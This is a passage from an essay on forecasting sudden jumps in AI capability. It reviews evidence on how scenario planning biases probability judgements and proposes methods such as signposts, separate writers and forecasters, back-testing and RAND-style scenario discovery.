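The errors were about 40% larger with scenarios, a difference of roughly 0.8 to 1 standard deviations. Scenarios didn't correct overconfidence either. The students' confidence implied too little variation in demand in 402 of 408 cases, with little difference between the three groups.

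Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid most attention to the scenario that matched the latest sales figure, so after a good week they believed the optimistic scenario and treated a random rise as a real change. Someone forecasting AI progress could make the same mistake if they read a take-off scenario just after a model has set a surprising record. In the related experiments of *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who read a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. Showing people both scenarios can therefore push their forecasts further apart.

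The phone sales experiment was a hard test for scenarios because nothing in the figures ever changed. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested the opposite case, using a business simulation in which participants had to abandon a successful strategy to keep succeeding. Those who first imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had worked very well. This is discouraging for AI forecasting, because people who have forecast well by extending a trend may be the hardest to prepare for its end.

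The business simulation is the closest of these experiments to a test of discontinuity, but its designers made change the right answer. Suppose a scenario exercise makes people 30 percentage points more likely to expect change, whether or not change is coming. It will look valuable in the business simulation and harmful in the sales experiment, though it has not helped anyone tell the two situations apart. A fair test needs some cases where change is coming and some where it isn't, with participants who don't know which they are facing.

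The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a large contest to forecast world events, trained some of its forecasters in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins says there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and describes this training as a rare exception. But the scenario lessons also taught people to question their assumptions and make their probabilities add up to 100%, so any benefit may have come as much from these lessons as from imagining futures.

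### Why a detailed future seems likelier

One reason scenarios distort probabilities is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with professional forecasters, among others. Some forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

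Scenario writers deliberately give reasons for the events they describe. Wright and Goodwin explain in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that people who imagine a chain of causes judge the whole chain more likely than the probabilities of its individual steps allow. They also note that a fully detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true. A take-off story that explains who made the discovery, why rivals missed it and how governments reacted will seem more convincing than the statement that AI capability will jump, but it must be less likely.

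*Support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, describes a different effect. It says that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems likelier the more support comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for one description and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because each part brings its own reasons to mind. Suppose a forecaster's support for "AI capability will jump by 2032" is 1 and their support for "it won't" is 9, so they estimate a 10% chance of a jump. They then consider three possible causes separately: a new paradigm, a sudden huge investment in computing power and a much better algorithm. If the supports for these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 2 and the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If the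 forecaster instead splits "it won't" into several detailed cases and its support doubles to 18, the estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

The theory doesn't show whether 5%, 10% or 18% is closest to the truth. Splitting an event into parts can remind people of something they had overlooked, and then the higher estimate is an improvement. But it can raise the estimate just as much when they had overlooked nothing. A set of scenarios that describes three kinds of take-off in detail and ordinary progress in a paragraph will therefore tend to make take-off seem more likely, whatever the evidence.

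Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) shows that scenario exercises can distort experts' judgement too. Wright and Goodwin put the study at about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts, who usually did no better than simple statistical models. Tetlock also gave experts scenario exercises that split a country's possible futures into more specific ones. The probabilities they gave these futures added up to more than one, which is impossible for futures that exclude one another.

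Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that foxes forecast better and that hedgehogs predict too much change. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes were more likely to inflate their probabilities, because they were readier to take each story seriously even though it supplied no evidence. The same openness helps when real evidence arrives. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19%.

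Schoemaker thought scenarios could use one error to offset another. If people are too sure that the present will continue, a vivid story that makes change seem too likely might bring them closer to the right answer. This can work only if the two errors are about the same size. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of a jump and someone estimates 1%, a story that raises their estimate to 6% may help, but one that raises it to 25% leaves them further off than before.

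### Four scenarios that add up to 140%

Suppose a forecaster divides AI progress up to 2032 into four futures that cover every possibility without overlapping. The forecaster gives each a probability, reads a detailed scenario for each, and then estimates each probability again separately. The second set of estimates adds up to 140%. The usual repair is to *rescale* them by dividing each estimate by the total, here 1.4.

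| Future | Before reading | After reading | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows or stops | 20% | 30% | 21.4% |
| The trend continues | 60% | 60% | 42.9% |
| Fast continuous take-off | 15% | 30% | 21.4% |
| Jump in capability | 5% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so someone can use them to calculate an expected cost. If the stories had inflated every probability by 40%, dividing by 1.4 would also recover the original estimates.

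Here the stories inflated the probabilities unequally. The estimate for the trend stayed at 60%, perhaps because the forecaster already found it easy to imagine, while the estimate for the jump rose from 5% to 20%. The forecaster therefore went from rating the trend twelve times as likely as the jump to rating it three times as likely, and rescaling preserves that ratio. The final estimate for a jump is almost three times the original one, although the forecaster may have learned only how a jump might happen.

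The higher figure could still be more accurate. If the story revealed a real route to a jump, 5% may have been too low, and even 14.3% may be too low. Rescaling can't show whether the story gave the forecaster a useful reminder or swayed them through vivid writing, because it uses only the forecaster's answers.

The calculation also works only if the four futures cover every possibility and do not overlap. If there is a 10% chance of an outcome outside the four descriptions, their probabilities should add up to 90%, and the probability of the jump falls to 12.9%. If two of the futures overlap, separate estimates can correctly total more than 100%. For example, AI might follow its trend until 2030 and then jump, so the forecaster needs a rule for classifying that case before adding up the estimates. Real sets of scenarios are even less suitable for rescaling, because the scenarios rarely exclude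 one another or cover every possibility.

Forecasters can keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100% by dividing up 100% from the start. Haran's Carnegie Mellon University dissertation describes a method in which people give a probability to each interval in the full range of possible values, with the total fixed at 100%. In the experiments, this reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. The method works best for quantities such as a benchmark score, where the intervals clearly cover every possible value. It doesn't stop people from giving too much probability to the outcome they have just read about.

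### How far the results apply to AI forecasters

None of these experiments tested AI forecasters. Most participants were students, and many answered questions about subjects they had no reason to study closely. AI forecasters know more about their subject, and many have practice in giving probabilities and keeping them consistent. They can also compare a story with measured trends. They should be less likely than undergraduates to give estimates that add up to more than 100%, though nobody has measured the difference.

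Expertise alone offers little protection against bias. Professional forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy, Tetlock's experts gave inconsistent probabilities, and the transport experts' advice shifted towards the scenario they were given. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports studies of managers and executives, as well as postgraduates, whose imagined futures changed dramatically after they were shown real but one-sided views of the business world. An AI workshop that opens with a talk about the latest breakthrough may well produce different scenarios from one that opens with a talk about failed products.

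Scenarios may do little to change firm opinions. At the port, after the first scenario, experts changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain of, compared with 71% of all judgements. Many AI forecasters have argued for their timelines in public for years. In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion barely changed participants' views on long-run AI risk. Scenarios may therefore affect policymakers who are new to the subject more than the specialists who write the scenarios.

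The exercises are also much shorter than serious scenario work. A student might read two paragraphs about phone sales, while a scenario team spends months on research and argument. A longer project might correct more errors, because people have time to check the story against evidence. It might also make the errors worse, because people spend months imagining the same few futures in detail. Phadnis and colleagues' workshops lasted one day and the other experiments were mostly short, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger.

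To settle whether scenarios help people anticipate jumps in AI, researchers would have to score forecasts against later events. They could randomly assign forecasters to write scenarios, study past trends or do neither, then compare the accuracy of their predictions on questions with fixed dates. Jumps are so rare that this test would take a long time. Trend breaks and missed thresholds are more common, so researchers could learn sooner whether scenarios help people predict those.

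## Making room for a discontinuity without assuming one

Archetype methods include a transformation scenario whatever the subject, so its presence in a set of AI scenarios is not evidence that a transformation is likely.

Bayes' rule makes this circularity objection precise:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a jump is coming / chance of the evidence if no jump is coming)

If a method requires a jump, its set of scenarios will include one whether or not a jump is actually coming. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and finding a jump in the set leaves the odds of a real one unchanged. Likewise, if a method always includes a baseline scenario that continues the trend, the presence of that scenario is not evidence for continuity.

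Given this objection, we can't treat a scenario about a sudden jump in AI capabilities as evidence that one will happen, but the scenario can still be useful. Schools schedule fire drills without expecting a fire, because a drill may reveal a locked exit. Similarly, a scenario about a jump may reveal that a regulator has nobody who could test the new system, which is worth knowing even if the jump is unlikely.

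A scenario can be somewhat informative if its authors were free to leave it out. For example, when GO-Science promoted take-off from a wildcard to a main scenario, it had evidently come to think that take-off deserved more attention. But the underlying evidence is whatever changed its view, such as faster progress on benchmarks. A reader who has already taken that progress into account would be counting it twice by also treating the scenario as evidence.

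### Generating and weighting

To avoid circular reasoning, a group has to separate *generating* scenarios, or deciding which futures to describe, from *weighting* them, or deciding how much probability or planning importance each one deserves. The group can include unlikely scenarios freely, since each takes only some time and attention. The probabilities have to come from evidence outside the set of scenarios, such as the base rate of jumps in other technologies.

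People who include a discontinuity scenario without estimating its probability often treat all their scenarios as equally likely. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of a jump by 2032, and one of four scenarios contains a jump. Equal weighting puts the chance at 25%, five times too high. If a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in a jump, its expected benefit is £5 million at the correct probability, so it isn't worth buying. At 25%, the expected benefit appears to be £25 million, and the precaution seems worth buying. Decision theorists call equal weighting the Laplace criterion, but it is meant for cases where nobody has any reason to think one future more likely than another.

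A forecaster can legitimately change the probability in response to a *signpost*, an observable event, named in advance, that should shift belief from one scenario towards another. Suppose a forecaster gives a jump a 10% chance and chooses a signpost that is three times as likely to appear if a jump is coming as if one is not. The prior odds of a jump are 1 to 9. If the signpost appears, they become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

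It may be easier to imagine 1,000 possible futures, 100 of them with a jump. If the signpost appears in 60% of the futures with a jump and 20% of the 900 without one, it appears in 60 plus 180, or 240 futures. Of those 240, 60 contain a jump, which is again 25%. If the signpost does not appear by its deadline, 760 futures remain, 40 of them with a jump, and the probability falls to about 5%.

Counting scenarios and observing the signpost both gave 25%, but only the forecaster who used the signpost risked being wrong. The count would have stayed at 25% whatever happened in the world, and would have fallen to 20% if someone had added a fifth scenario about something else.

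### Listing what could break the trend

A group can identify possible discontinuities without reserving a place for them by asking what keeps a trend going. The group chooses a metric, lists the conditions that the trend has depended on, and asks how each could fail or suddenly improve. It must include stalls, or it will find only reasons for faster progress. Sarma and colleagues name five possible causes of a new "AI winter", a long period of little progress: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. The table includes these along with causes of faster progress.

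| What the trend depends on | How it could slow or stop | How it could speed up or jump |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Credit tightens | A government pays for a vastly larger training run |
| Chips and power | A war or shortage cuts supply | A new chip design makes computation much cheaper |
| Data | Developers run out of good text | Artificial data removes the limit |
| Methods | Current designs reach a plateau | Someone finds a new paradigm |
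| AI's help with research | The easy gains run out | The feedback loop starts to sustain itself |
| Public consent | A backlash or new law halts projects | An emergency programme lifts restrictions |
| Measurement | A test reaches its maximum score | Test questions leak into the training data |

For each entry, the group then records the likely size of the change, how long it would take and what people would see beforehand. Some entries have fairly specific dates. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Most entries would cause a trend break, and only a few, such as the new paradigm and the much larger training run, could plausibly cause a jump. The last row covers false alarms, in which the score changes without any change in the AI.

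Listing causes can also distort the weights. People seldom assign a probability much below 2% to a cause they can picture. If a group lists twenty independent causes and gives each 2%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A group that listed forty would get 55%. It is safer to estimate the total probability of a jump first and then divide it among the causes. A group that starts with 10% might give four percentage points to a new paradigm, two to a huge training run, one to everything else on the list and three to causes nobody has thought of.

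The last three points leave some room for a complete surprise, but they don't help anyone prepare for it because the group can't say what it would look like. Otherwise, the procedure covers only breaks whose causes someone in the group can name, and computer scientists may well think of more new algorithms than new laws. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

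### Different people for the two tasks

People who have spent months on a scenario are badly placed to judge its probability, since a vivid story can make its events seem likelier. An organisation could therefore give the tasks to different people:

1. A group of writers produces the scenarios and reduces each to a one-sentence claim with a metric, a size and a date.
2. A separate group of forecasters receives the claims, the trend data and the relevant base rates, but not the stories, and gives each claim a probability.
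3. The forecasters read the stories and may revise their probabilities, but only if they name the fact or mechanism that changed their minds.
4. The organisation publishes both sets of probabilities.

The third step keeps what is useful in a story, such as a promising line of research the forecasters had overlooked, while discouraging changes to their forecasts that come only from vivid writing.

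Some existing methods reverse Dator's order and use probabilities to decide which scenarios to write. Corin Katzke describes an example in a review of scenario methods for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies risks from AI. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey chose 14 uncertain features of AI's future, which gave about 15 million combinations. They asked experts to forecast each feature, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters of answers. Katzke notes that the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Clustering may also leave out the future that most needs a separate scenario, because if only two experts in a hundred expect a jump, their answers are unlikely to form a cluster.

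Convergence Analysis's AI Clarity research programme separates exploring scenarios from evaluating strategies. This division is useful, but the programme still both generates scenarios and assesses their plausibility during the exploration stage.

Separate groups won't help much if everyone in them has read the same essays and works for the same few companies. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also suggest giving more weight to forecasters with good records on short-term questions, though those forecasters may not do as well on long-term ones. Forecasters also can't weigh a future that the scenario writers didn't think of, unless they insist on a "none of these" category.

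### Signposts fixed in advance

After a surprise, almost anyone can explain how it fits their theory. A signpost prevents this only if forecasters write it down beforehand, with a deadline, a person or source to decide whether it has happened, and its probability under each scenario. For example, someone who expects a new paradigm might write that, by the end of 2028, a model built on a new principle and trained with a hundredth of the compute used for the best language models will match them on a broad test.

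Forecasters' estimates of how strongly a signpost favours a jump are still judgements. From a starting probability of 10%, a signpost that is 1.5 times as likely when a jump is coming as when one isn't should raise the probability to 14%, and one that is six times as likely should raise it to 40%. Forecasters can also count the same news twice. Two independent signposts, each three times as likely if a jump is coming, should raise 10% to 50%. If the second always follows the first, it adds no information, and the probability should rise only to 25%.

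Many proposed signposts are about timing and don't distinguish a jump from a steep trend. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. METR put the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it will reach two working weeks around the start of 2027 without a jump. The signpost is a sensible test of long timelines, as they intend, but reaching it on that schedule would not be evidence of a discontinuity.

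The signposts for a jump depend on its cause. An enormous data centre under construction may be a sign of a much larger training run, while an obscure paper may be the only advance sign of a new paradigm. People can watch only for causes they have already imagined. For any other jump, the earliest sign is the jump itself, so frequent measurement matters more than the choice of signpost. If a jump is equally likely on any day of the year, the average delay in detecting it is six months with annual assessments and about two weeks with monthly ones. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, with systems designed to detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

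They also warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right response depends on circumstances that planners can't foresee. This warning is slightly at odds with their call for explicit triggers, but the two are compatible if a trigger commits people only to reconsider. A ministry can promise to raise its estimate and hold a meeting within a month without promising to pass a particular law. If it commits to nothing, it can too easily explain the signpost away.

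### Back-testing on past dates

Researchers can test a method for anticipating breaks by applying it to the past. They choose a date such as 1990, give the method only what people knew then, and compare its output with what happened over the next ten years. They need a rule for choosing which technologies to include, because a sample of famous breakthroughs would make any method that predicts breakthroughs look good. They also have to count both missed breaks and false alarms, which are predicted breaks that never came.

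Suppose they test three methods on 100 trends, of which ten broke within ten years.

| Method | Missed breaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the trend will continue | 10 | 0 |
| Always predict a break | 0 | 90 |
| Predict a break for the 25 trends with the most warning signs | 4 | 19 |

A researcher who counted only missed breaks would choose the method that always predicts a break. This is a numerical example of the circularity objection, because that method treats every trend the same. The method based on warning signs does distinguish between trends, since 6 of the 25 it flagged broke (24%), compared with only 5% of the other 75. A warning was nearly three times as likely before a break as before a continuation, so it is about as strong a piece of evidence as the signpost in the earlier example.

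The best method also depends on how harmful a missed break is compared with a false alarm. If a missed break is less than about three times as harmful, trusting the trend every time is best. If it is more than about 18 times as harmful, always preparing for a break is best. The warning signs are useful only between these limits.

A test of this kind needs a large sample. With ten breaks, a method that caught six could have a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Hindsight is harder to deal with, because anyone who runs the test now knows that the internet succeeded, and a language model trained on later texts would be biased in the same way. The researchers could hide the names and dates, but then the participants would see only a curve and couldn't reason about what might break it. The comparison of old scenario sets by Hines and colleagues avoids part of this problem, since the scenario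 writers didn't know the future. However, it can't be used to count false alarms, because every set made with the archetypes includes a transformation.

Testing forecasts on future events avoids hindsight completely. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. They also want outsiders to replicate the influential timeline models, build rivals with different structures, and look for scenarios in which each model's predictions fail. But even these tests can be hard to interpret, because forecasts can affect what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about transistors had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies that fell behind the curve expected to lose to those that kept up. A forecast of steady progress may likewise prove accurate partly because the industry planned around it.

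Back-testing can reveal a general tendency to miss breaks, including breaks that nobody at the time imagined, but it can't identify the next one. Warning signs that preceded past breaks may be absent if AI breaks its trend in a new way, so a method that relies on them could miss it.

### Scenario discovery

*Robust decision making*, developed largely at RAND, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas the methods so far start with possible futures. Lempert (2020), one of its developers, argues that scenarios chosen by experts can be ambiguous, biased and irrelevant to the decision at hand, and that the analysis should produce scenarios rather than start from them. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied this idea to water management in California.

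The method produces scenarios through *scenario discovery*. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define these scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Analysts describe the plan, its goal and every uncertainty that could affect the result. They run a computer model over hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without treating any of them as the forecast, and mark every run in which the plan fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. That description becomes the scenario, and the analysts can revise the plan and repeat the process.

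An invented example shows how this could work for AI. A government needs 12 months to build safeguards, and wants them ready before the best AI reaches a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The horizon is now 12 hours. The government doesn't know the doubling time *D*, in months, or whether a jump will multiply the horizon by some factor *J* during the year. The plan fails if

12 × *J* × 2^(12/*D*) ≥ 167

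| Jump during the year | The plan fails if the horizon doubles in less than |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 months |
| Twofold | 4.3 months |
| Fourfold | 6.7 months |
| Eightfold | 15 months |

Suppose the analysts now try every whole number of months from 2 to 12 with each of the four rows, for a total of 44 runs. The plan fails in 21 of them. One simple scenario, "a jump of at least fourfold", covers 22 runs, and the plan fails in 16 of those.

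Lempert gives two measures for judging such a scenario. *Density* is the share of cases inside the scenario that matter for the policy, here 16 failures out of 22 cases, or 73%. *Coverage*, used here in a narrower sense than the coverage of a scenario set, is the share of all such cases that fall inside the scenario, here 16 of 21 failures, or 76%. Most of the five failures it misses come from rapid growth without a large jump. Adding a second scenario, "the horizon doubles in three months or less", raises coverage to 20 of the 21 failures and density to 77%. A good set should also be small enough for people to understand.

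These scenarios include a jump only because it breaks the plan. If the safeguards took only a month to build, the scenarios would not have included one. The analysis also showed that the plan can fail without a jump, which a workshop that set out to write about discontinuity might have missed. Testing the assumptions together matters too, because the plan survives a six-month doubling time without a jump, and a fourfold jump with a 12-month doubling time, but fails if the fourfold jump comes with the six-month doubling time. Katzke points out that Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law under different AI futures, had 486 combinations to consider and so mostly examined one factor at a time. That saves work but can hide failures that occur only when factors combine.

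Treating the share of failed runs as a probability brings back the circularity, because that share depends on the values the analysts chose to try. The plan fails in 48% of the runs. If they add a sixteenfold jump, it fails in 58%, although nothing in the world has changed. Scenario discovery finds unexpected combinations of assumptions, but analysts have to put each assumption into the model. If they had left *J* out, the plan would have failed in only two of 11 runs, both with very fast growth, and no amount of computing would have produced a jump scenario.

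This method's main advantage is that it narrows the question about probability. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach about 83 hours after a year without a jump, and about 166 hours with a twofold jump, which is almost exactly the limit. The government therefore needs to know only how likely a twofold jump or a somewhat faster trend is, and both are much easier to study than the probability of superintelligence appearing overnight.

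RAND's *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* describes how the Port of Los Angeles considered whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise, including a sudden increase in the rate of rise, which would be a trend break. The analysts looked for the conditions under which doing the work at the next upgrade would pass a cost-benefit test. *Informing Decisions with Climate Information at Different Levels of Confidence* describes the general approach as finding the thresholds at which the decision should change, then gathering scientific evidence about them. The port still needs some idea of how likely an extreme rise is, but only enough to tell whether the probability is above or below a certain level.

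### Planning without a probability

Some planners reply that they don't need probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. The RAND review's first recommendation is to use AGI forecasts in the same way, to structure scenarios rather than to set dates to plan around. On this approach, a jump deserves attention if it is possible and would do enough damage. The circularity objection no longer matters, because nobody claims the scenario is evidence.

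The review makes seven other recommendations, two of them about how governments use forecasts. It says governments should build their capacity to adapt, with clear triggers for reassessment, and should connect forecasts to choices. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a new policy would raise or lower that chance, so forecasters should estimate how it would change under different policies. The other five recommendations are about better information: more varied methods, independent checks on influential models, continuous testing of AI systems, faster monitoring, and better records inside AI companies of how much research AI does.

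Katzke reaches a similar position because AI forecasts have been unreliable and forecasters have no clear set of past events from which to estimate a base rate for an AI catastrophe. He recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because it helps people find the right questions to forecast. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but he expects most to work in some and fail in others, leaving planners to decide which scenarios are more likely. This brings back the problem that scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

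Sarma and colleagues try to postpone the problem by favouring investments that are useful in many futures. Technical experts in government, laboratories that can test AI systems, and forums for international negotiation would all be valuable whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. This is good advice, but other policies make sense only on particular timelines, and Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to say so openly. Examples are strict near-term safety rules, which depend on powerful AI being close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which depends on it being further off.

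The review also acknowledges that preparing too early could do harm. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over new ones, obstruct open-source developers and weaken defensive uses of AI. They could also discourage research, and nobody would be able to measure how much was lost. People can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution if they never have to say how probable the catastrophe is.

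### Choosing with a limited budget

Written plans cost little, so a government can write one for every future that seems plausible and damaging. But it can't afford staff and equipment for all of them, so it has to choose. Suppose it has £10 million, enough for one of two preparations.

| Preparation | Damage it would prevent | Chance of needing it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a jump in AI capability | £600 million | 5% | £30 million |
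| For a long stall in AI progress | £100 million | 20% | £20 million |

With these figures, the government should prepare for the jump. If the chance of a jump were 2%, the expected saving would be £12 million. Preparing for the jump would still be worth more than it cost, but spending the money on preparing for the stall would do more good. The better choice changes when the chance of a jump is 3.3%. Both futures are plausible and damaging at all of these probabilities, so the government can't use those two tests to choose between them.

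Decision rules that avoid probability don't solve this problem. A government that always prepares for the worst case would prepare for the jump even if its chance were one in a million, then switch plans as soon as someone described a worse disaster. If it instead chose the plan that succeeds in the most scenarios, its choice would again depend on how many scenarios of each kind had been written.

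Preparations also take time, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of those they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines. If preparations for the jump have only an even chance of being finished in time, the expected saving in the table falls from £30 million to £15 million, and preparing for the stall becomes the better choice. A very sudden jump may therefore deserve less of the budget than a slightly slower one, even if it would do more damage.

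The government can make this choice without an exact probability. Advisers who put the chance of a jump at 4% and 25% should both recommend preparing for it, if they accept the other figures. An adviser who puts it at 2% should recommend spending the money differently, so evidence that could settle whether the chance is 2% or 4% is more useful to the government than evidence that could settle whether it is 4% or 25%.
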